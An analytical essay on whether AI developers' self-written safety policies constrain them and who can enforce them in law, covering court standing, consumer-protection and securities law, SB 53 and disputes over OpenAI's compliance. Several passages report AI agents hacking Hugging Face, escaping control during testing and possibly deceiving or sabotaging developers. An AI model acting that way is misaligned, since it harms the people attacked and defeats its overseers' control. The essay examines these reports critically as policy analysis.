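If Anthropic succeeds in making Claude follow its constitution, it could become more important to control Anthropic. The constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of its customers, so a model that follows the ranking more reliably gives the company more power. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If this worked, the model would be a check on the company. But Anthropic wrote that instruction and can remove it, and it decides which models the constitution covers.

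Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and told *Time* that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. Abiri concludes that the constitution doesn't govern the military models, which is a somewhat stronger claim than Anthropic's. He has better evidence from February 2026, when the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Abiri points out that it based this refusal on its contract with the department.

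Some legal methods may also work for a company's safety policy. The company could ask a dozen people to read a draft, see where they disagree about what it requires, and rewrite those passages. That would make the policy clearer, and clarity is one of Fuller's requirements for law. But even if all the readers agreed that the policy forbids a release, they couldn't stop the company from going ahead with it.

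### The case against self-government

Several writers have argued in 2026 that voluntary rules don't amount to government at all. Rost (2026) makes this argument most systematically, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He applies six tests from political theory to six arrangements, including sentencing software in American courts, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each test. The table compares his ratings of the voluntary commitments with his ratings of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI.

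| Test | What Rost asks | Voluntary commitments | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Are there public reasons that the people affected could accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can somebody outside correct or halt the system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Failing | Adequate |
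| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement keep working if part of it fails? | Failing | Strained |

Rost argues that publishing more information won't solve the problem. He contrasts frontier developers with the makers of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. The program's method is secret but simple enough for a statistician to assess, so a law requiring disclosure would mostly deal with the secrecy. Frontier developers write their own standards, run the tests and interpret the results, which Rost calls self-referential opacity. Further disclosure would therefore give outsiders more of the company's own account of itself.

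He is right that no outside body runs these commitments, but he overstates the point when he writes that "no external standpoint exists". He doesn't work for a frontier developer, yet he judges developers' commitments by his own standards. No outsider has the power to demand answers from developers and impose consequences. That is a serious failing in a system of government, but outsiders can still see that the system is failing.

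Rost gave all the ratings himself and acknowledges that another analyst might reasonably disagree with some. At least one looks inconsistent. He rates the UK AI Security Institute as failing on corrigibility because it can't force developers to change their models, but rates the developers' own commitments as only strained because developers can correct themselves. But the same developers can also correct themselves when the Institute tests their models. Rost also directs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, which may incline him to find that existing arrangements fall short.

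His evidence about Anthropic is also out of date, because he judged the policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company provided for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Even for that version, "self-reporting with no external verification" is too harsh, because Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures.

Rost admits that he can't tell whether the commitments did badly because frontier AI is so hard to oversee or because they are voluntary. That uncertainty matters less for the comparison with law, because the main difference between the commitments and law is that the commitments are voluntary. A manufacturer regulated by the FDA can state in advance what changes it will make to a device that keeps learning, and any change beyond those limits triggers a new review. Rost says developers try something similar in their safety policies, but they enforce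 the limits themselves. A developer that adopted the FDA's method could still amend its policy freely within agreed limits, but would need outside approval to go beyond them.

Abiri argues that Claude's constitution lacks authority because no political community wrote it or authorised anyone to write it. Anthropic has been open about its intentions, but "publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs". He points out that Anthropic knew how to consult the public, because in 2023 it helped to run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine measures and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

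The experiment supports Abiri's claim that consultation is feasible. It gives less support to his claim that the public disagreed with Anthropic on the half of the principles that didn't overlap, because principles can differ without conflicting. A thousand Americans can't authorise rules for people in dozens of other countries. Abiri's essay is short, and he uses it partly to recommend his own proposal for public participation in writing such documents.

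He is also writing about Claude's constitution, so his objection may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. It would be odd to object to the policy merely because the public didn't write it. I don't need my neighbours' permission to resolve not to play the drums after ten o'clock, but I can't decide for them that drumming until ten is acceptable. Anthropic can likewise restrain itself without anyone's permission, but doing so doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

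Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about borrowing from older institutions. They list fifty, including the referee, the jury, the recall of faulty cars and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They argue that almost all of them began as one rule that somebody adopted without waiting for a complete system. For example, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks formed a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and could expel them. The law later took over this kind of supervision.

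The New York banks are a good example of how rules can be worth having before a legislature passes them. But those banks examined one another, and each could lose its membership if the others found against it. A developer that only examines itself hasn't taken even this first step towards a legal system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe the limits of these comparisons. Peer review is too slow for frontier AI. Bank supervisors have power only within their own borders. Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer can't recall them as a carmaker recalls cars. And an AI system might read its safety checklist and plan around it, which an aircraft can't do.

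The paper calls its fifty examples illustrations and doesn't claim that they prove anything about AI. Its four writers chose examples to fit their argument, so we can't use the list to estimate how often similar rules had no effect. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose, and would benefit if companies took their advice.

### How rules constrain without a court

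Rules can restrain powerful people even when no court will enforce them. British monarchs have signed every bill Parliament has passed since 1708, and no court would order a king to sign one. He signs because everyone expects him to, and because a refusal would cause a crisis.

A company's rules can work in a similar way. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a chief executive who wants to release a model despite a weak risk assessment first has to persuade the officer responsible for the policy. The company's Risk Reports must also include its reasons for going ahead, as GovAI notes. If the chief executive argues partly that the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the release needs the approval of the board and the Trust. Any employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously.

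He can overcome all of these obstacles, and they won't slow him down much if everyone involved wants to release the model. But each gives somebody a chance to object, and outsiders can test the written reasons. thezvi thinks the policy depends mainly on trust, but still counts the Risk Reports and the power of several people to block a major step among the commitments that matter most.

Anthropic has also promised to admit serious risks in its Risk Reports, even if it goes ahead despite them. A court that found a defendant was behaving dangerously would not normally let him continue. But such an admission would be valuable to critics, who could quote it to legislators and to the company's own staff.

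We shouldn't credit the policy with every cautious decision. Anthropic paused releases in November, but a careful company might have done the same without a policy.

Social media companies have gone further in imitating courts. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts and gives written reasons. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) accepts that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. He thinks they can justify how Meta moderates posts, but not Meta having so much power over public debate. Similarly, good procedures at an AI company can give us more confidence that it applied its threshold for dangerous models properly, but they don't show that it was entitled to choose the threshold for everyone.

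### Whose reading counts

A developer might still argue that somebody has to interpret its policy, and that it has appointed people to do so. It might conclude that their reading should outrank an outsider's, just as a judge's reading of a statute outranks a journalist's.

Hart discussed what gives such readings their authority by imagining a game without a scorer. The players keep score themselves and mostly agree because they are all trying to apply the same scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer, his rulings become final, and a player who says "that was a goal" can no longer change the result. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it correctly. Otherwise they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says.

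Hart's example shows that a final ruling can be wrong. Spectators can see that the ball crossed the line and say so, even though the result will stand. A judge's ruling binds the parties but doesn't oblige anyone else to agree with it. So even if Anthropic's officer did have a judge's authority, outsiders could still criticise the officer's reading, as law professors and newspapers criticise judges.

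The officer doesn't have that authority over outsiders in any case. The players have to accept the scorer's ruling because they agreed to let him decide, and litigants have to accept a court's because the legal system gives it jurisdiction over them. Anthropic's staff have agreed to work under its officer, but its critics haven't. In a dispute with them, the company is like a player in the game without a scorer. Its claims may be correct, but they have no more authority than its critics' claims.

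Under international law, when two countries disagree about what a treaty requires and neither has agreed to let a court decide, each may act on its own reading. Neither reading binds the other country. Governments still often accuse each other of breaking treaties, and some of those accusations are correct.

A company has an advantage over its critics because it can act on its reading of its safety policy. If its officer decides that the policy allows a release, the release will probably go ahead whatever anyone outside thinks. But this power over the model doesn't mean that the company understands the policy better than its critics do.

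An independent reviewer's reading may deserve more weight than either side's, even if she can't enforce it. In Sweden, a council of senior judges publishes its opinion on whether proposed laws are sound, but parliament can pass them even if the council objects. Rosenbacke and colleagues like this arrangement because a government that ignores the judges has to do so openly. If a reviewer whom both sides trusted concluded that a developer had misread its own policy, the developer could still overrule her, but it would need to explain why she was wrong.

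### "We know what we meant"

The developer's best reply to an outside critic is that it wrote the policy, so it knows what the words mean. This reply can be decisive when the critic has misread a technical term.

But it isn't always obvious who counts as a policy's author. Several people may draft it before a board approves it, and they may have different ideas of what it requires. People also leave the company. thezvi notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes of February 2026, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments they replaced. To find out what his predecessors meant, he would have had to ask colleagues or read documents, which he could do more easily than an outsider.

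A promise can also mean something other than what the person making it had in mind. Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report "every six months", then publishes one in January and the next in September. When critics complain, it says it always meant six months from the end of the period covered by the last report, which was March. The drafters may have meant this. But the explanation is absurd if the January report couldn't have covered events in March, and even a more plausible one might not help readers who had taken the words in their ordinary sense.

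Courts usually interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood it to mean. If a term is ambiguous, they may read it against the side that wrote it, since that side could have been clearer. A safety policy isn't necessarily a contract, but the same reasoning applies when a company publishes one to reassure people. The company can't benefit from the ordinary meaning of its words while recruiting staff and then claim a private meaning when the promise becomes inconvenient.

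The timing of a company's explanation also matters. A definition published with the policy is part of what readers relied on, but an explanation first given after an apparent breach may be an excuse. American courts are similarly wary of legislators who say, years after a vote, what they meant by a statute. They prefer records from the time, such as committee reports and debates.

He et al. complain that the people who write principles for AI models leave no such records to help with later disputes. Anthropic does keep a changelog and marked-up copies of earlier versions of its safety policy. If the company claims that an amendment only clarified the policy, a critic can compare the old wording with the new. If the amendment plainly allowed something the old wording prohibited, the critic has good reason to reject the claim, even if it comes from the person who drafted both versions.

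## Who can enforce a safety promise in law

A court can decide what a company's promise meant, even if the company disagrees, but only if someone sues who has legal standing, which is the right to bring the claim. A critic doesn't get that right just by wanting an answer. She can have it, though, even if her own hypocrisy means she lacks the moral standing to blame the company.

### Injury, causation and redress

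Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show three things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). She must have suffered a concrete injury of her own or face an imminent one. The defendant must have caused it. A ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it, for instance through damages or an order to stop.

Hugging Face could probably show all three for the attack of July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems and a court could make OpenAI pay for the damage. A schoolteacher in Ohio who was appalled to read about the attack couldn't show them. She also couldn't sue Anthropic in a federal court for publishing a Risk Report late, because the delay didn't harm her in particular.

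It is harder to sue over harm that hasn't happened yet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the harm wasn't "certainly impending". A farmer who might die in a pandemic started with an AI model's help would face the same obstacle. A court might well call the harm speculative, because a criminal would first have to get past the model's filters, make a pathogen and release it. If she waited until her injury was certain, a lawsuit would come too late to protect her.

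People can lack standing even when the defendant has wronged them in the same way as people who have it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue over the agency's careless procedures, because nobody outside the agency had seen the files of the other 6,332. Those people were still right that the agency had been careless about them too.

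### Why these limits don't apply to criticism

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". One reason to read this strictly is that a judgment is an exercise of state power. A court can make a company hand over documents, pay damages or withdraw a product, and it can jail people who disobey. If anybody could ask for such orders, judges would be supervising every policy that somebody disliked, which is mostly a job for legislatures and public agencies. People with something at stake also tend to gather better evidence, which matters because a ruling can decide the law for others in the same position.

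Suppose the teacher writes to a newspaper that OpenAI was careless. She can't force the company to produce its records or change its tests, so she isn't using state power. If she argues badly, someone else can write a better letter the next day, whereas a badly argued lawsuit may set a precedent that leads courts to reject stronger claims. She has nothing at stake, so she may have looked into the matter less thoroughly than Hugging Face has, but readers can check what she says.

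A company could rightly reply that criticism also does damage, since it can lower a share price or drive away customers. Companies can sue people who harm their reputations with false statements. But in those cases the court asks whether the statement was false and how careful the speaker was, not whether the company had injured or employed her.

The Supreme Court has made the same distinction between suing and speaking. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it ruled unanimously that a group of doctors lacked standing to challenge the rules on an abortion drug, but said they could take their objections to the agency, to Congress and to their fellow citizens. It did not decide whether the doctors were right about the drug.

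### Promises as contracts

Someone who wants to enforce a safety framework as a contract would normally have to show that the company offered it as part of a bargain and that she gave something in return. This is difficult when a company publishes a policy to the general public. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed claims by passengers of Northwest Airlines, which had given their records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. The judge didn't think a general statement of policy was a contract, and the passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy. Most customers of AI companies probably haven't read a safety framework either.

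American courts sometimes enforce a promise even though nothing was given in return for it. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect someone to rely on it, that someone must have relied on it, and it must be unjust to leave them without a remedy. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have a better claim than most people. She would still have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy that the board could amend. Even if she won, the court would be more likely to award her some lost salary than to order Anthropic to stop training a model.

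If a company puts a safety promise in a contract with a customer or a government, the other party can enforce it. Members of the public usually can't, even if they would benefit from the promise, unless the contract was meant to give them that right.

### Deceptive statements to the public

Consumer-protection law doesn't require a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Private citizens can't sue under the federal law the FTC enforces, but the agency can investigate for them. It is examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to find out what dangers their technology poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*.

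California used to let anybody sue a company for deceiving the public. In 1998 an activist called Marc Kasky sued Nike over letters and press releases defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories, though he didn't claim that Nike had harmed him. The state's highest court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled the next year. In 2004, after some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses, California's voters restricted the right to sue to people who had lost money or property. Kasky couldn't bring the same case today, but that doesn't affect whether his accusations were accurate.

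Private people can still sue over their own losses. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* combines a claim under this law with claims for negligence and a defective product.

Rival companies may also be able to sue. A federal law on false advertising lets a business claim damages if it loses sales because of a competitor's false advertisement, but doesn't let deceived customers do so. So a developer with poor safeguards might have standing to challenge another developer's safety advertising in a case where a careful academic did not.

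State attorneys general can sue without having been injured themselves. The Florida Attorney General's office based its complaint against OpenAI on its authority to enforce the state's law on deceptive practices "in the public interest". It has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

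California sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly over its safety claims. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

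These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that California was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every lab has the problem, that is a good reason to regulate them all, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI claimed to have controls that it lacked.

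Outsiders can help an attorney general build such a case. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, his office invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorneys general can also criticise a company without suing it. In August the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) joined other states in a letter to OpenAI, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was in fact secure or isolated.

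Vague claims are hard to challenge under any of these laws. "We take safety seriously" is closer to a boast than to a statement of fact, and courts tend to assume that reasonable people don't rely on boasts. A claim like "We test every model on computers that can't reach the internet" is easier to challenge because it is specific enough to be false.

### Statements to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so investors may now be able to sue over some of its safety claims. People who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company's registration statement, the document it files before selling them, contained a false statement about something important. For other statements, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. They must also have bought or sold shares, so neither the farmer nor someone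 who decided against investing can sue.

Many safety claims are judgements, which are harder to call false than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a pharmacy company's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. Suppose a developer tells investors that it believes the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, without mentioning that it has never tested the most capable one. Even if the belief is sincere, the statement could mislead investors, who would naturally assume that the developer had done the tests.

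Policies cause a different problem. In 2010 the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard resigned after breaking the company's code of ethics. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publicising the code. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017 because it thought such a code expressed aspirations and didn't guarantee that everybody was following it. A court might treat the non-binding goals in Anthropic's Roadmap the same way. A false report that Anthropic had completed one of those goals would be harder to excuse.

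Securities law protects investors' money, so it is an awkward way to protect anyone else. If a false safety claim endangered the public but did not affect the share price, investors might have no loss to recover.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit all of humanity, and a charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. If everyone OpenAI was meant to benefit could sue, it might spend its money on legal fees instead of that purpose. The state attorney general therefore usually enforces a charity's purpose, though others, such as its directors and, in some circumstances, donors, can also sue.

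Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million through an intermediary. He left its board in 2018, founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, and sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

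Musk lost on 18 May 2026, because a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. According to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he hadn't understood what OpenAI was becoming until 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been so close to the company in its early years that he should have known sooner. The inside knowledge that might have made him a better critic therefore weakened his case.

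Musk announced that he would appeal the dismissal, which stands unless the appeal succeeds. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported in July that his company xAI had gone to the same appeals court, but that was in a separate case about trade secrets.

Musk is right that the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also didn't establish a general right for donors to enforce a charity's purpose, although his claim did reach trial. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but Musk lost because he sued too late.

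The attorneys general of California and Delaware have clearer authority. In September 2025, while reviewing the restructuring, they told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it (MLex, 2025). They later allowed the restructuring on conditions. Critics who thought California had asked for too little couldn't enforce the mission themselves, so they tried to persuade its attorney general, Rob Bonta, to do it. A petition from outside groups, published by the San Francisco Foundation, had asked him to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Musk's lawsuit may therefore have helped other critics even though he lost.

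### Laws about safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they are following it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and many of them have signed a code of practice that includes adopting a safety framework.

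| Law | Who enforces it | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Send him or her evidence, but not sue under the Act |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Complain to it, if their business builds on a model. A panel of independent experts can also alert it to serious risks |

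None of these laws lets a member of the public sue a developer for breaking its own framework. An attorney general can decline to sue for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a lack of staff, so we can't infer from an attorney general's inaction that the company obeyed the law.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company, so it is important to know which document the law covers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher says that Anthropic doesn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher thinks contains no binding precautions. If she is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaching its legal duty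 to follow its framework, and a critic who accused it of breaching that duty would be wrong.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, so it took in $1 million in less than half an hour. A public finding that a company had broken its framework might harm the company more than the fine would.

Some lawmakers have tried to give outside auditors a larger role. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Gallagher warns that an audit is worth little if the company can write an easy standard for itself, and she would like an independent body to write the standards, as one does for American accountants. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits, which might have made it harder for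 people injured by a model to get compensation. The 2025 draft of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way for anyone to report an auditor's misconduct. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the governor recently signed two bills on AI safeguards, but doesn't name them.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is much weaker than any of these statutes. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what CBS News describes as a "statement of principles", voluntarily promising to maintain "robust internal controls". Nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the Accord, whereas under SB 53 the state can punish a company for breaking the rules it chose for itself. But if a company falsely advertised that it was complying with the Accord, a regulator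 might be able to treat the advertisement as deceptive.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards to stop models with "High" cybersecurity ability from deceiving developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had treated the new model as High, but the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

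In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It conceded that readers could think any internal use of a High model required the safeguards. It said it had meant that a model needed them only if it combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

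OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI needs to be right about two questions, one of which is what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. OpenAI's admission that its wording could give the stricter impression also counts against it, because it could have amended the wording before the release. The drafters may well have meant what OpenAI says they meant, but OpenAI published this explanation only when it released a model that seemed to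 need the safeguards.

The other question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It also reported that the model had made steady progress through long simulated attacks, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress after tens of hours. This doesn't prove that the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, particularly as OpenAI never defined how much would be enough. But OpenAI didn't apply the caution it had shown about cyber ability to autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but left out the safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy.

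OpenAI can't easily argue that it had the safeguards anyway. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, and thought the results suggested this model was unlikely to misbehave. But it admitted the monitoring happened after the fact and wouldn't have met its own standard for containing such a model.

The text of the framework favours the Midas Project, but the evidence about autonomy is inconclusive. A court might still excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance as reasonable and in good faith, though that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and on the front of his complaint he cited the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

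Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack involved other models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law in February. The Midas Project's September charge that OpenAI hadn't published promised risk assessments is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a second policy published in May to comply with SB 53, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

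OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the law. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so an assessment under it couldn't have produced the missing tier.
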